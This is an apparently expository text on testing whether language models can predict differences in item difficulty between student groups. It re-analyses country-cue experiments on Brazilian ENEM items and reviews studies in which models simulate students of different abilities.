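Testing for tracking requires real results for two groups on the same items. For each item, subtract one group's actual percent correct from the other's to get the real gap, and do the same with the model's estimates to get the predicted gap. Then fit a straight line through the items:

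predicted gap = intercept + slope × real gap

With x for the real gaps, y for the predicted ones and bars for averages, the usual least-squares formulas are

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

intercept = ȳ − slope × x̄

The predicted gaps track the real ones if the slope is near 1, the intercept is near 0, and the points lie close to the line. The model then predicts a gap of about 30 points where the real gap is 30, and about 5 where it is 5. A slope near 0 means the predicted gaps are unrelated to the real ones. A negative slope means the model predicts the largest gaps where the real ones are smallest. A slope above 1 means it exaggerates the differences between items. If the slope is near 1 but the intercept is −10, the model gets the differences between items right but predicts every gap about 10 points too low.

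If a model shifts every item by the same amount, the slope is 0 and the intercept equals the shift. This suggests that the shift reflects a generalization about the group, such as "students there are weaker", and contains no information about where they struggle. The generalization may be true, but it can't help anyone choose items for that group.

Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's removes the overall average and the item effect, which are the same for both groups. The average predicted gap then gives the difference between the two cue effects. The slope depends only on the item-by-cue effects and the remaining error.

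The slope also equals the correlation between predicted and real gaps multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. A slope of 0.5 can come from a model whose predicted gaps are all exactly half the real ones, or from a model whose gaps vary by the right amount but have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real ones. Doubling the predicted gaps would correct the first model but not the second, so a study should report the correlation alongside the slope.

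A slope of 1 is the right target only if both gaps are in the same units. A researcher with ratings from 1 to 10 would have to convert them to percentages first or rely on the sign of the slope and the correlation. Chance error in the real gaps pulls the slope towards zero. With 1,000 students in each group and about half of them answering correctly, a gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the true gaps vary between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, this error barely lowers the slope. If they vary by only 3 points, even a perfect model would get a slope of about 0.64.

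Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar regression on their social-norm data. For each society, they subtracted the average rating of a scenario across all societies from that society's own rating, then regressed the models' differences on the real ones. Average slopes ranged from 0.17 to 0.44, depending on the model and the region of the world. For the gap between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic ones. The models' ratings gave practically no information about which behaviors the two countries judge differently.

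### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has real results for groups A and B on five items and asks a model to estimate the percent correct in each group. The researcher runs each prompt ten times, and the table shows the averages. The placebo column gives the difference between the estimates for schools with a green door and schools with a blue door. The last column shows how much the estimate for group A changes when the researcher rewords the prompt. All the numbers are invented.

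| Item | Real A | Real B | Real gap | Estimate A | Estimate B | Predicted gap | Placebo gap | Change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 88 | 73 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 76 | 58 | 18 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 63 | 52 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 33 | 17 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 22 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 45 | 15 | 62.6 | 47.6 | 15 | 0 | 2 |

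The average predicted gap is 15 points with the cue, compared with 0 for the placebo and 2 for the rewording. If single replies have a standard deviation of 4 points, each predicted gap has a standard error of about 1.8, so run-to-run error cannot explain the 15 points either. The cue therefore has a real effect, and the gap it produces exactly matches the actual gap between students.

The item-by-cue effect looks much less convincing. The predicted gaps differ from their average by 0, 3, −4, 2 and −1 points, or 2 points on average, ignoring signs. The placebo gaps differ from their average by nearly as much, 1.6 points on average.

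To compute the slope, take each real gap minus the average of 15, which gives −5, 15, −5, −10 and 5. Multiply these by the differences for the predicted gaps and add up the products:

(−5 × 0) + (15 × 3) + (−5 × −4) + (−10 × 2) + (5 × −1) = 40

The squared real differences add up to 25 + 225 + 25 + 100 + 25 = 400. The slope is 40/400 = 0.1, and the intercept is 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 13.5. Run-to-run error alone gives the slope a standard error of about 1.8/√400 = 0.09, so 0.1 is barely distinguishable from zero and very far from 1.

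The model has thus taken about 15 points off every item for group B. A teacher of group B who relied on it would expect items 2 and 4 to be 18 and 17 points harder for the group, but the actual differences are 30 and 5 points. Five items are too few for a real study, since one unusual item could change the slope considerably.

### Tiny shifts can be statistically significant

Models can easily produce thousands of ratings, and with enough ratings almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a cue lowers ratings on a ten-point scale by 0.05 on average, and the change varies between items with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.1, so the shift can't be distinguished from chance variation. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.01, and a shift this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. But 0.05 points is still too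 small to affect how anyone uses an item.

Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B decide whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, yet the difference was highly statistically significant. The model did show the stereotype, since its underlying scores shifted towards "nurse" when the person was changed to a woman. But the shift was about half a unit, while the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and it almost never changed the answer.

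Repeated runs can also make a sample look bigger than it is. Ten runs on each of 100 items give 1,000 ratings but still only 100 items, and similar items may not be fully independent. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, used 150 scenarios that combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations. GPT-5's estimates varied 0.49 times as much between societies as the survey results did. The 95 percent interval was 0.42 to 0.57 when the researchers treated the scenarios as independent, and it widened to 0.38 to 0.62 when they accounted for there being only 15 behaviors.

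### Good correlations can hide wrong gaps

Items that are hard for one group are usually hard for another, so a model that can order items by difficulty will produce estimates that correlate well with almost any group's results, even if it ignores the cue. In the worked example, the rank correlation between estimates and real results is 1.0 for group A and 0.9 for group B. But group A's real results, used as estimates for group B, would also score 0.9. The item effect produces most of the correlation within each group, and it cancels out when the gap between groups is calculated.

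Eriksson and colleagues' results show the same contrast on a large scale. Within a society, the models' estimates correlated with people's ratings of the 150 scenarios at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. When the researchers compared societies on one scenario at a time, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for chance error in both the survey and the models' replies raised it to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models were much better at estimating which behaviors are more acceptable within a society than at estimating where a given behavior is more acceptable.

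## What naming a country did to difficulty ratings of Brazilian exam questions

In their study of ENEM, the Brazilian high school exam, Brant and colleagues also added the clause "students in {Country}" to their prompts and had four models rate the difficulty of every item again, once for each of seven countries. They wanted to know whether the ratings would follow real differences in performance between countries or only shift slightly and erratically.

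Naming a country shifted the ratings by about a third of a point on the 1–10 scale. The right size for that shift depends on what the ratings were supposed to measure, and the only true difficulties available for comparison came from Brazilian examinees.

### How the experiment worked

The seven countries were Brazil, China, the Dominican Republic, Finland, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Philippines. A limited budget restricted the experiment to four of the study's ten models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Microsoft's Phi-4, and a small version of Meta's Llama-3 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each model rated all 1,031 items for each country, for a total of 28,868 ratings per prompt across the four models.

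The study changed only the country clause in its prompts, but six of the eight already name Brazil or ENEM. One of them asks for help with questions for "Brazilian high school students in their last year", so adding "students in Finland" gives the model two conflicting descriptions of the same students. Five of the prompts also include two example items, a hard one rated 9 and an easy one rated 2. These ratings stay the same whichever country is named, and a model could reasonably take them as setting the scale for students in every country.

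Brant and colleagues evidently tested the country cue with several prompts, since they compare results between prompts. They do not specify which prompt or prompts produced their main figures.

### The residual and two measures of plasticity

The basic quantity is the residual, the true difficulty minus the predicted one. For item i, model m and country c,

Δ(i, m, c) = y(i) − ŷ(i, m, c)

where y is the item's official difficulty on the 1–10 scale and ŷ is the model's rating. A positive residual means that the model rated the item too easy. Suppose an item has an official difficulty of 6, and a model rates it 4 for students in Finland and 5 for students in the Philippines. The residuals are 2 and 1. The true value is 6 in both cases, because it does not depend on the country in the prompt.

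To get the Plasticity Index, the researchers average a model's residuals over all items in a subject, separately for each country, and take the standard deviation of the seven averages:

PI(m, s) = SD over countries of the average Δ(m, c, s)

where s is the subject. They also calculate the variance of each item's seven residuals and average this over the items. They call the result "quasi-linear variance" (QLV), but it is simply the average within-item variance across countries.

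The official difficulty, y, is the same for all seven countries, so it doesn't affect how much the residuals vary between them. Replacing the official difficulties with random numbers would leave both measures unchanged. They therefore measure only plasticity and can't detect tracking.

The two measures can also give different results. If a model rates one item 3 for Finland and 5 for the Philippines, and another item 5 for Finland and 3 for the Philippines, both countries average 4. The Plasticity Index is zero, although every rating changed by two points. The within-item variance includes these changes, but it also includes run-to-run error. A model whose ratings did not depend on the country but varied randomly between 4 and 5 on every item would have a within-item variance of about 0.25. Its Plasticity Index would be close to zero, because random errors mostly cancel in an average over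 about 260 items.

Brant and colleagues conclude from o3's higher within-item variance that it had the strongest structured response to the cue. But they ran the other models they accessed through an online service at a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, while o3 used its own fixed setting. Some of o3's extra variance may therefore be ordinary randomness.

### How much the ratings moved

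Brant and colleagues report a spread of about 0.35 points between countries. Models answered in whole numbers, so two countries' averages would differ by 0.35 if the models rated 35 of every 100 items one point lower for one country than for the other.

The paper doesn't specify whether 0.35 is the gap between the highest and lowest countries or a standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.35 would imply a gap of about a point. The analysis of variance shows that the first reading fits the paper's other results better.

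Analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares the variation between group averages with the variation within the groups. The ratio of the two, F, is around 1 when the groups differ only by chance. For the country names, F was between 13 and 18, depending on the subject, and the probability of values this large arising by chance was below one in ten trillion. There was also an interaction between model and country in every subject, meaning that the same country name affected different models differently.

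Because F grows with the number of ratings, partial eta squared is a better guide to the size of an effect. It is the share of the variance that a factor accounts for, leaving aside what the other factors explain:

partial η² = F × df₁ / (F × df₁ + df₂)

Here df₁ and df₂ are the degrees of freedom, which count the independent comparisons in the effect and in the leftover variation. With seven countries, df₁ is 6. Human Sciences has 267 items, each rated by four models for seven countries, which makes 7,476 ratings. Subtracting the 28 combinations of model and country leaves df₂ = 7,448. With F = 17.59, the country accounts for 105.5/(105.5 + 7,448), or 1.4 percent of the variance. For the interaction between model and country, df₁ is 18.

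| Subject | Items | F, country | Share of variance | F, model by country | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Sciences | 267 | 17.59 | 1.4% | 5.07 | 1.2% |
| Natural Sciences | 263 | 14.10 | 1.1% | 5.93 | 1.4% |
| Languages | 237 | 17.77 | 1.6% | 4.32 | 1.2% |
| Mathematics | 264 | 12.99 | 1.0% | 5.18 | 1.3% |

The paper does not report these shares, which assume one rating for each combination of item, model and country. The published p-values support this assumption. For example, an F of 17.59 with 7,448 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is exactly the value printed in the paper.

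The F values also imply that the standard deviation of the country averages was only 0.10 to 0.13 times that of the leftover variation. If 0.35 points were the standard deviation of the country averages, the leftover variation would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. But in the main experiment, these four models had typical errors of only 1.8 to 2.2 points after the researchers corrected for each model's average offset. So 0.35 is most likely the difference between the highest and lowest country averages.

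The interaction is about as large as the effect of the country itself. If all four models adjusted their ratings to match how students in these countries perform, their ratings should mostly move in the same direction for each country. An interaction could still arise because some models adjust more than others, but one this large suggests that much of the response is specific to each model.

### Where the ratings were most sensitive

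The cue had more influence on items in the middle of the scale (4 to 6) and on items that originally had pictures. Brant and colleagues also report the greatest sensitivity in mathematics, especially for Phi-4. Mathematics has the lowest F for country, which is compatible with high sensitivity because the models' errors vary most in that subject, so a shift of a given size makes up a smaller share of the variance.

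Some of this pattern would be sensible, since gaps in percent correct tend to be widest on items of medium difficulty and countries differ more in mathematics than in reading. But mathematics was also the only subject in which the choice of prompt significantly affected the size of the errors even without a country name, so the models may simply be less stable there. Mathematics also had the highest share of items with pictures, at 63 percent compared with 13 percent in Human Sciences, so the sensitivity to pictures and the sensitivity in mathematics could have the same cause.

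For comparison, the researchers measured how much each item's rating varied across their eight prompts. The typical standard deviation was 1.0 points for o3, 1.1 for Phi-4, 1.4 for Llama-3 and 1.6 for GPT-4o, so choosing another prompt often changed a rating by more than a point. This comparison is too rough to show that the country name had no effect, because these figures describe single items while the 0.35 is a difference between averages, and the eight prompts differ by whole paragraphs. It does suggest that anyone using such ratings should worry about the rest of the prompt before the country name.

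### How much should they have moved?

A shift of 0.35 points looks small, but whether it is too small depends on how much student performance really differs between the countries. Brant and colleagues used rankings from PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, in which the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) tests 15-year-olds around the world. They compared only the order of the countries, but PISA scores can also be used to estimate how large the shift should be.

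*International Comparisons* (NCES, 2020), from the US government's education statistics agency, lists average reading scores for all seven countries in the 2018 round of PISA. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) gives the newest averages. The 2025 table doesn't list a change since 2022 for China or Luxembourg, so 2018 was probably the latest round that included all seven countries when the experiment took place.

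To convert score points into standard deviations, one can use OECD's *How did countries perform in PISA 2018?*, which puts the average standard deviation of reading scores within OECD countries at 99 points. On the ENEM scale, each unit of b is worth 1.5 points. If one standard deviation in PISA corresponds to one unit of ability in ENEM, ratings should differ from those for Brazil as follows:

| Country | Reading, 2018 | Reading, 2025 | Standard deviations from Brazil, 2018 | Expected change in rating |
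|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (four provinces) | 555 | 527 | +1.43 | −2.2 |
| Finland | 520 | 474 | +1.08 | −1.6 |
| Hungary | 476 | 452 | +0.64 | −1.0 |
| Luxembourg | 470 | 443 | +0.58 | −0.9 |
| Brazil | 413 | 408 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominican Republic | 342 | 346 | −0.72 | +1.1 |
| Philippines | 340 | 367 | −0.74 | +1.1 |

The largest gap in 2018, between China and the Philippines, was 215 points. That is 2.2 standard deviations, or 3.3 points on the rating scale, which is about nine times the observed spread of 0.35.

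The calculation treats difficulty as relative to the students named in the prompt, as if each country had calibrated the items separately with zero at its own average. A rater thinking in percent correct would arrive at nearly the same figure. If an item has b = 0, a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.2, and the average Brazilian is at zero, the PISA gaps in the table imply that about 82 percent of the Chinese students and 48 percent of the Philippine students would answer correctly. When 0 to 100 percent correct is mapped evenly onto a scale from 1 to 10, this difference of 34 percentage points comes to 3.0 points.

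Several other assumptions could be wrong:

- Reading scores stand in for ability in all four subjects. In mathematics, the gap between the highest and lowest of the seven countries in 2018 was larger, at 266 points.
- Fifteen-year-olds stand in for students finishing high school. In Brazil, the Dominican Republic and the Philippines, the 2018 sample covered only 50 to 75 percent of people that age.
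- The Chinese results come from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, and a model may reasonably think of the whole country. Without China, the largest gap is 180 points, which would be worth 2.7 points on the rating scale.
- Curricula are ignored. If an item asks about Brazilian history, Finnish students may find it harder than Brazilians do, however well they read.

None of the first three objections changes the conclusion much. Even at 2.7 points, the expected spread is almost eight times the observed one. The curriculum is a more serious objection, because for some items it could cancel or reverse the expected difference.

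A more basic objection is that the official difficulties are values of b, which naming a country should normally leave unchanged. On this reading, the ideal spread is zero, and a model that moved its ratings by only 0.35 points did rather well. Calling the plasticity "limited", as Brant and colleagues do, makes sense only if the ratings were supposed to change with the group.

The prompts don't make clear which reading is right, although two of them define the ends of the scale by how many students answer correctly, which suggests that ratings should differ by country. If a model correctly lowered its ratings for Finland for this reason, its residuals would rise, and the analysis would count this as a stronger tendency to underestimate difficulty. The residual measures an error under both readings only for Brazil.

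### The match between Llama-3 and PISA

Brant and colleagues also correlated each model's seven country averages with the countries' PISA reading ranks. The rank correlation was significant only for Llama-3, at 0.93. This might look like evidence that Llama-3, the smallest of the four models, had learned something about how students in different countries perform.

The correlation probably runs in the wrong direction, though. Among these seven countries, China has rank 1 and the Philippines, in 2018, rank 7. If rank 1 is the best, as is usual, a positive correlation means that the average residual rises as the countries get weaker. The residual is the true value minus the prediction, so a higher residual means a lower difficulty rating. Llama-3 would therefore have rated the questions as easier for students in weaker countries, whereas tracking real differences would mean rating them as harder.

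This conclusion depends on how the researchers coded the ranks, which they do not state. If they gave the best country the highest number, the direction is right. The conclusion also depends on how they calculated the residual, which the paper defines inconsistently. The section on the country cue and the description of that experiment's method define it as true minus predicted, but the general section on metrics defines it as predicted minus true. Reversing either the ranks or the residual would make the direction right.

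Under the more natural coding, the other three models (GPT-4o, o3 and Phi-4) did better than Llama-3. Their correlations were all negative, which would mean somewhat higher difficulty ratings for weaker countries. None was statistically significant, but with only seven countries, only a very strong correlation would be.

The correlation of 0.93 is also weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.0025 suggests. Llama-3's order of the seven countries matched the PISA order except for two swaps between countries with consecutive ranks. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 17 come at least this close to the PISA order and another 17 come as close to its reverse, so the exact probability is 34/5,040, or about 0.007. The published p-value comes from an approximation that works poorly for so few countries. Since the researchers tested four models, the probability that at least one would produce a correlation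 this strong by chance, in either direction, is up to 2.7 percent. That is still low, but not low enough to support strong conclusions.

The paper also does not name the PISA round it used. The Dominican Republic scored two points higher than the Philippines in 2018 and 21 points lower in 2025. Switching the order of these two countries would move the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on where the two swaps were.

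Even a firm correlation would not show what Llama-3 was responding to. The OECD reports that income per person accounts for 44 percent of the variation in countries' average reading scores, so a model that only associated some country names with wealth could produce an order resembling PISA's. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, which matters because Llama-3 was the least responsive of the four models. It could barely rank the ENEM items by difficulty, with rank correlations from −0.21 to 0.10, depending on the prompt.

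### What the missing controls leave open

Brant and colleagues do not report repeating any prompt. This hardly matters for the country averages. Even if single ratings varied between runs with a standard deviation of a full point, an average over 1,031 items would have a standard error of only 0.03, far too little to explain a spread of 0.35. The lack of repeated runs is a serious problem for interpreting changes in individual items, however, because it is impossible to tell how many would have occurred with an identical prompt. Since each model's ratings had a similar distribution for every country, the researchers concluded that the cue mainly shifts individual items, but some of those shifts may be variation between runs.

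The lack of a placebo is harder to excuse. Each country name appeared in the same clause, so the wording around it cannot explain the differences between countries. But seven arbitrary phrases of the same form might also have produced a spread of 0.35. This is a real possibility for at least one of the four models, because in a placebo experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, a Llama 3 model reacted to irrelevant details about as much as to cultural ones.

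A placebo would also help explain another result. Brant and colleagues report that adding a country made the models underestimate difficulty even more, particularly in mathematics and for GPT-4o and o3. If every country name lowers the ratings, from China to the Philippines, the cause can't be the students' performance. Perhaps any added mention of students has this effect.

The ANOVA also wrongly treats all ratings as independent, although this probably does little harm. Each item appears 28 times, once for every combination of model and country, and some items get bad ratings whatever the country. A paired analysis would remove these differences between items before comparing countries, but the ordinary analysis leaves them in the unexplained variation, which makes the F values too small. The country effect is therefore probably even more significant than reported. For the same reason,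 the shares of 1 to 1.6 percent understate how much of the variation within a single item comes from the country.

The researchers checked whether their results would survive a correction for each model's average error, but the check was almost certain to succeed. The correction added the same number to all of a model's ratings, which cannot change the differences between them. The researchers found the differences between countries largely unchanged and concluded from this that the cue effect was not a simple shift in level.

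The largest limitation is that ENEM provides item difficulties only for Brazilian examinees, and there are no corresponding figures for students in Finland or the Philippines. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Without those figures, the real gaps between countries cannot be calculated for each item, so the predicted gaps cannot be regressed on them. The PISA comparison can address only the cue effect, not whether a model can predict which questions Finnish students would find relatively hard. The TIMSS items would allow that test.

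### The researchers' conclusion

Brant and colleagues conclude that plasticity in these models is "limited and noisy rather than consistently aligned with real performance gaps", and they advise against putting country names into prompts used for real exams. They are right about alignment in the sense that nothing in the experiment demonstrates it. "Limited" is also right if the ratings were meant to reflect percent correct in each country, but "noisy" is harder to accept, at least for the averages, which differed between countries by far more than chance would explain. It would be more accurate to call the shifts small, systematic and of unknown origin.

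The researchers describe the PISA comparison as purely descriptive and treat analyses outside their main comparison of models as exploratory. They warn that a country name is a coarse stand-in that mixes language, curriculum and culture, and that translating the questions and describing the pictures may have added noise. Richer descriptions of the students might also lead the models to behave differently. A country name also leaves out large differences between students. In every country that took part in PISA 2018, the gap between the top and bottom 5 percent of readers was larger than the gap between the average scores of the best and worst countries.

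The results may not hold for current models, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest evidence is from Eriksson and colleagues' study of social norms, in which GPT-5 reproduced about half of the real spread between societies, compared with an estimated one-ninth here. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 on exam items, but they varied the student's ability instead of the country, with prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency."

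## Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of student

A researcher can have a language model take a test as a simulated student and estimate each item's difficulty from the model's right and wrong answers, instead of asking the model how hard the item is.

Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, trace the idea of simulating students to the tutoring software of the 1980s and 1990s, whose designers had to write down every typical error by hand. They also cite a review of simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019, almost half of which offered no formal validation.

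Ability cues are a good place to start validation because the direction of their expected effect is obvious. A simulated weak student should answer fewer items correctly than a simulated strong one, and checking this requires no data from real students.

### Weak, average and strong students

Li and colleagues gave their 21 models the four exams described earlier and told them to answer as a weak, an average or a strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 solved 92.4 percent of the SAT math items with no role, 91.4 percent as a weak student and 92.3 percent as a strong one. GPT-4.1 scored higher on SAT reading and writing as a weak student (91.5 percent) than with no role (88.8 percent).

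The weak role lowered accuracy in 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam, raised it in 35 and left it the same in two. Li and colleagues describe the changes as generally in the expected direction, but these results hardly support that, since chance could easily produce such a split.

A model that can solve an item keeps solving it even when asked not to, a problem they call a "curse of knowledge." However, their prompts were very short and deliberately left the model to work out what a weak student is like. They did not try showing the models examples of real students' errors.

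The same roles had more effect when the models rated items instead of answering them. No single role helped reliably, but averaging each item's ratings over the roles raised the mean rank correlation with real difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this gain came only from averaging, which partly cancels the random errors in the ratings, and not from successful simulation, in which each role would contribute its own view of the item.

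A rough calculation shows what their explanation requires. If k sets of ratings are equally accurate and correlate with each other at r, averaging them multiplies their correlation with the truth by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With four sets (no role and three roles), GPT-5's improvement by a factor of 1.38 requires an r of about 0.36, so its ratings in different roles would have to agree rather poorly. Li and colleagues do not report trying the obvious control, which is to average four ratings from the same prompt without any role. If that also raised GPT-5 to 0.47, the roles would have contributed nothing.

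### Average students in a given grade

Srivatsa and colleagues found much larger but unreliable effects. They told 11 models to answer as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12 and expressed each model's ability as a percentile among American students in that grade, so a model that imitated the average student perfectly would score at the 50th percentile. The instruction barely affected o3-mini, which stayed above the 98th percentile in grade 4 math. Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th in grade 4 reading. On average the models moved closer to the 50th percentile, but no combination of model and prompt came close to it in every grade and both subjects.

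The most detailed of their prompts also has a flaw that better models would not fix. It instructs the model to consider whether an average student would be likely to get the item right, then to answer correctly if so and choose the most likely wrong answer if not. A model given the exact Philippine results for the five TIMSS items tabulated earlier would answer all five wrongly, because fewer than half of the students got each one right. It would score zero, although the real students averaged 30 percent.

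### Fifth-graders who read too well

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with real children. It uses reading tests taken by 2,359 students in grades 4 to 6 in Norway, with 750 questions on 156 short texts. Balog and Bakken set aside half of the school classes and replaced each of the 1,198 students in the other half with a simulated student who answered the same questions. They prompted for the answers of "a typical 10-11 year old student" and added that the student may not always answer correctly.

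The real students got 68.7 percent right on average. The six models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got between 95.6 and 98.5 percent. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference.

Balog and Bakken also compared the spread of individual scores, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The two halves of the real students differed by 0.006, while the models differed from the real students by 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing, which got 37.8 percent right, was closer to the real students than any model, at 0.518.

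Part of this mismatch comes from the study's design. Balog and Bakken asked for answers from the same typical student 1,198 times, so even a perfect imitation of that student would have produced too narrow a spread. But the repetition can't explain why the averages were 27 to 30 points too high.

Random guessing also ordered the questions by difficulty better than the models did, with a rank correlation of 0.32 against 0.15 to 0.29. Guessing probably predicts difficulty because of the question formats. A guesser has an even chance on a true-or-false question but very little chance of ticking exactly the right set of boxes, and the children found the checkbox questions hardest too. Any study that mixes formats needs a random-guessing baseline, because a simulation can look informative just by doing worse on questions with more possible answers.

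Balog and Bakken then tried to lower the scores in three ways. First, they asked the models to answer as a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. Llama-3.3-70B scored much as before, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about 7 points of the real average.

The second was to turn correct answers into wrong ones at random until the average matched. This also brought the spread of scores close to the real one (a divergence of about 0.1), but the rank correlation with the questions' real difficulty dropped below 0.1. A realistic distribution of scores is therefore poor evidence of a realistic simulation, since someone can produce one without knowing anything about the questions.

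The third was to limit the model's memory. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts and answered from those facts alone. This brought Llama-3.3-70B within 4 points of the real average and raised its rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.30. In another version, the model saw the question first and could note only two facts. Across both versions and all six models, only two of the twelve results ordered the questions better than random guessing. The real students in the other half of the classes reached a rank correlation of 0.85.

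### The right averages and the wrong items

Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026), in *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, got the averages right without any such methods. They gave GPT-4, now a very old model, a 30-item English reading test and asked it to fill in a spreadsheet with the answers of 671 test-takers at five levels of English. The number of test-takers at each level matched that in a real group of 671. In the most detailed version, GPT-4 also received a syllabus describing the levels.

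With the syllabus, the simulated average at every level was within 2.4 percentage points of the real one. At the lowest level, the simulated average was 21.9 percent and the real one was 21.3 percent. At the highest, the simulated average was 90.4 percent and the real one was 92.8 percent. A researcher who checked only these averages would conclude that the ability cue worked almost perfectly.

The simulated and real results were very different on individual items. On item 6, 84 percent of the simulated test-takers but only 38 percent of the real ones chose the correct answer. On item 27, the figures were 34 and 79 percent. GPT-4's simulated test-takers did steadily worse as the test went on, from about 85 percent correct on the first six items to 34 percent on the last eleven. The real results had no such regular pattern.

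Across the 30 items, the simulated percentages have a Pearson correlation of about 0.45 with the real ones. Assuming only that each item is a little harder than the one before gives a correlation of 0.42. So GPT-4's answers contained almost no information about the items beyond their position. It may have produced plausible scores for each level without working through the questions as a student at that level would.

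### Letting different models be the class

If one model can't imitate students of different abilities, a researcher can use several models of different abilities and let each answer as well as it can. Li and colleagues tried this by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of their 21 models. The rank correlations between the estimated and real difficulties were 0.13 on the medical exam, 0.31 on Cambridge reading, 0.30 on SAT reading and writing, and 0.39 on SAT math. These are almost the same as the average correlations for a single model's difficulty ratings, so combining the answers of all 21 models was no more useful than asking one typical model to rate the questions.

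Newer work on medical exams also uses the models' confidence in their answers. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* tested 13 open-weight models on the 667 items from the US medical licensing exam and on 528 items from the exam that certifies American physician assistants. It recorded whether each answer was right and the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The probability adds information because a model can choose the right answer while giving a wrong one a probability of 40 percent. In the training data, the probabilities of the best model for each exam had rank correlations with difficulty of 0.33 and 0.39, compared with 0.27 on both exams for right and wrong answers.

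Asking models which of two items is harder worked better. The same study had models compare each item with about 40 others, in both orders, and turned the results into a difficulty scale. Together with simple features such as question length, the comparisons reached 0.43 on the licensing exam and 0.45 on the physician assistant exam in the test data. Adding the models' own answers raised these figures to 0.45 and 0.48, but the confidence intervals for both gains included zero. A single direct rating per item from Claude Opus 5 did about as well, at 0.44 and 0.49. The models played no roles when they took the test, so the study is evidence about whether test-taking helps estimate difficulty, not about cues.

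### Simulated classrooms

The best results for simulated students come from Acquaye and colleagues, who used 631 multiple-choice math items from NAEP, the US national assessment (228 for grade 4, 282 for grade 8 and 121 for grade 12). They asked ten open-weight models to answer as classes of up to 300 students, with the mix of NAEP levels given earlier. Each prompt included the grade, the level, a definition of what students at that level can do, the topic of the item and an instruction to "completely forget that you are an AI model".

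Here the ability cue worked in the right direction, with estimated ability rising from each level to the next. In one item, a girl has saved $20 a week for three weeks towards a $240 flute, and the student must work out how many more weeks she needs. Answering as a Below Basic student, Gemma-2-9b, a small model from Google, calculated that three times 20 is 50, lost track of the problem and picked the largest option. It answered correctly in the other three roles. Some models made errors that did not affect their answers. On another item, Llama-3-8B wrote as a Below Basic student that two times five times eight is 40, but still chose the correct answer.

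For each item, the researchers compared the share of simulated students who answered correctly with the percentage of real students across the country who did. The ordinary correlations for classes of 300 appear below, with the models in order of how many items they solve when simply asked to solve them:

| Model | Items solved | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
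| Gemma-2-9b | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4b | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Combining the results of three Gemma models gave the highest figures, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82.

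Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are worse at math simulate students better, because they have real difficulty with the items. The four models that solved more than 90 percent of the items did simulate students worse than most of the Gemma models. Within the Gemma family, however, the weakest model was the worst simulator in grades 4, 8, and 12, and Llama-3-8b was the worst of all the models although four others solved fewer items. The results are better evidence that Gemma models simulate students well than that weak models do. Something else about how Google trained the Gemma models could be the reason.

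The simulated classes are also a poor guide to the mistakes students make. The most common wrong answer in the simulation matched the most common one among real students on 31 to 47 percent of items, depending on the model. The worst models did about as well as chance. The paper gives the chance level as 25 percent for items with four options, but only three of those options are wrong, so picking one of the three at random would match about a third of the time.

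### How much better than asking directly?

The same models did badly when Acquaye and colleagues asked them directly what percentage of students would answer each item correctly. Correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.14, and GPT-4o, which they added for this comparison, reached 0.15 at most.

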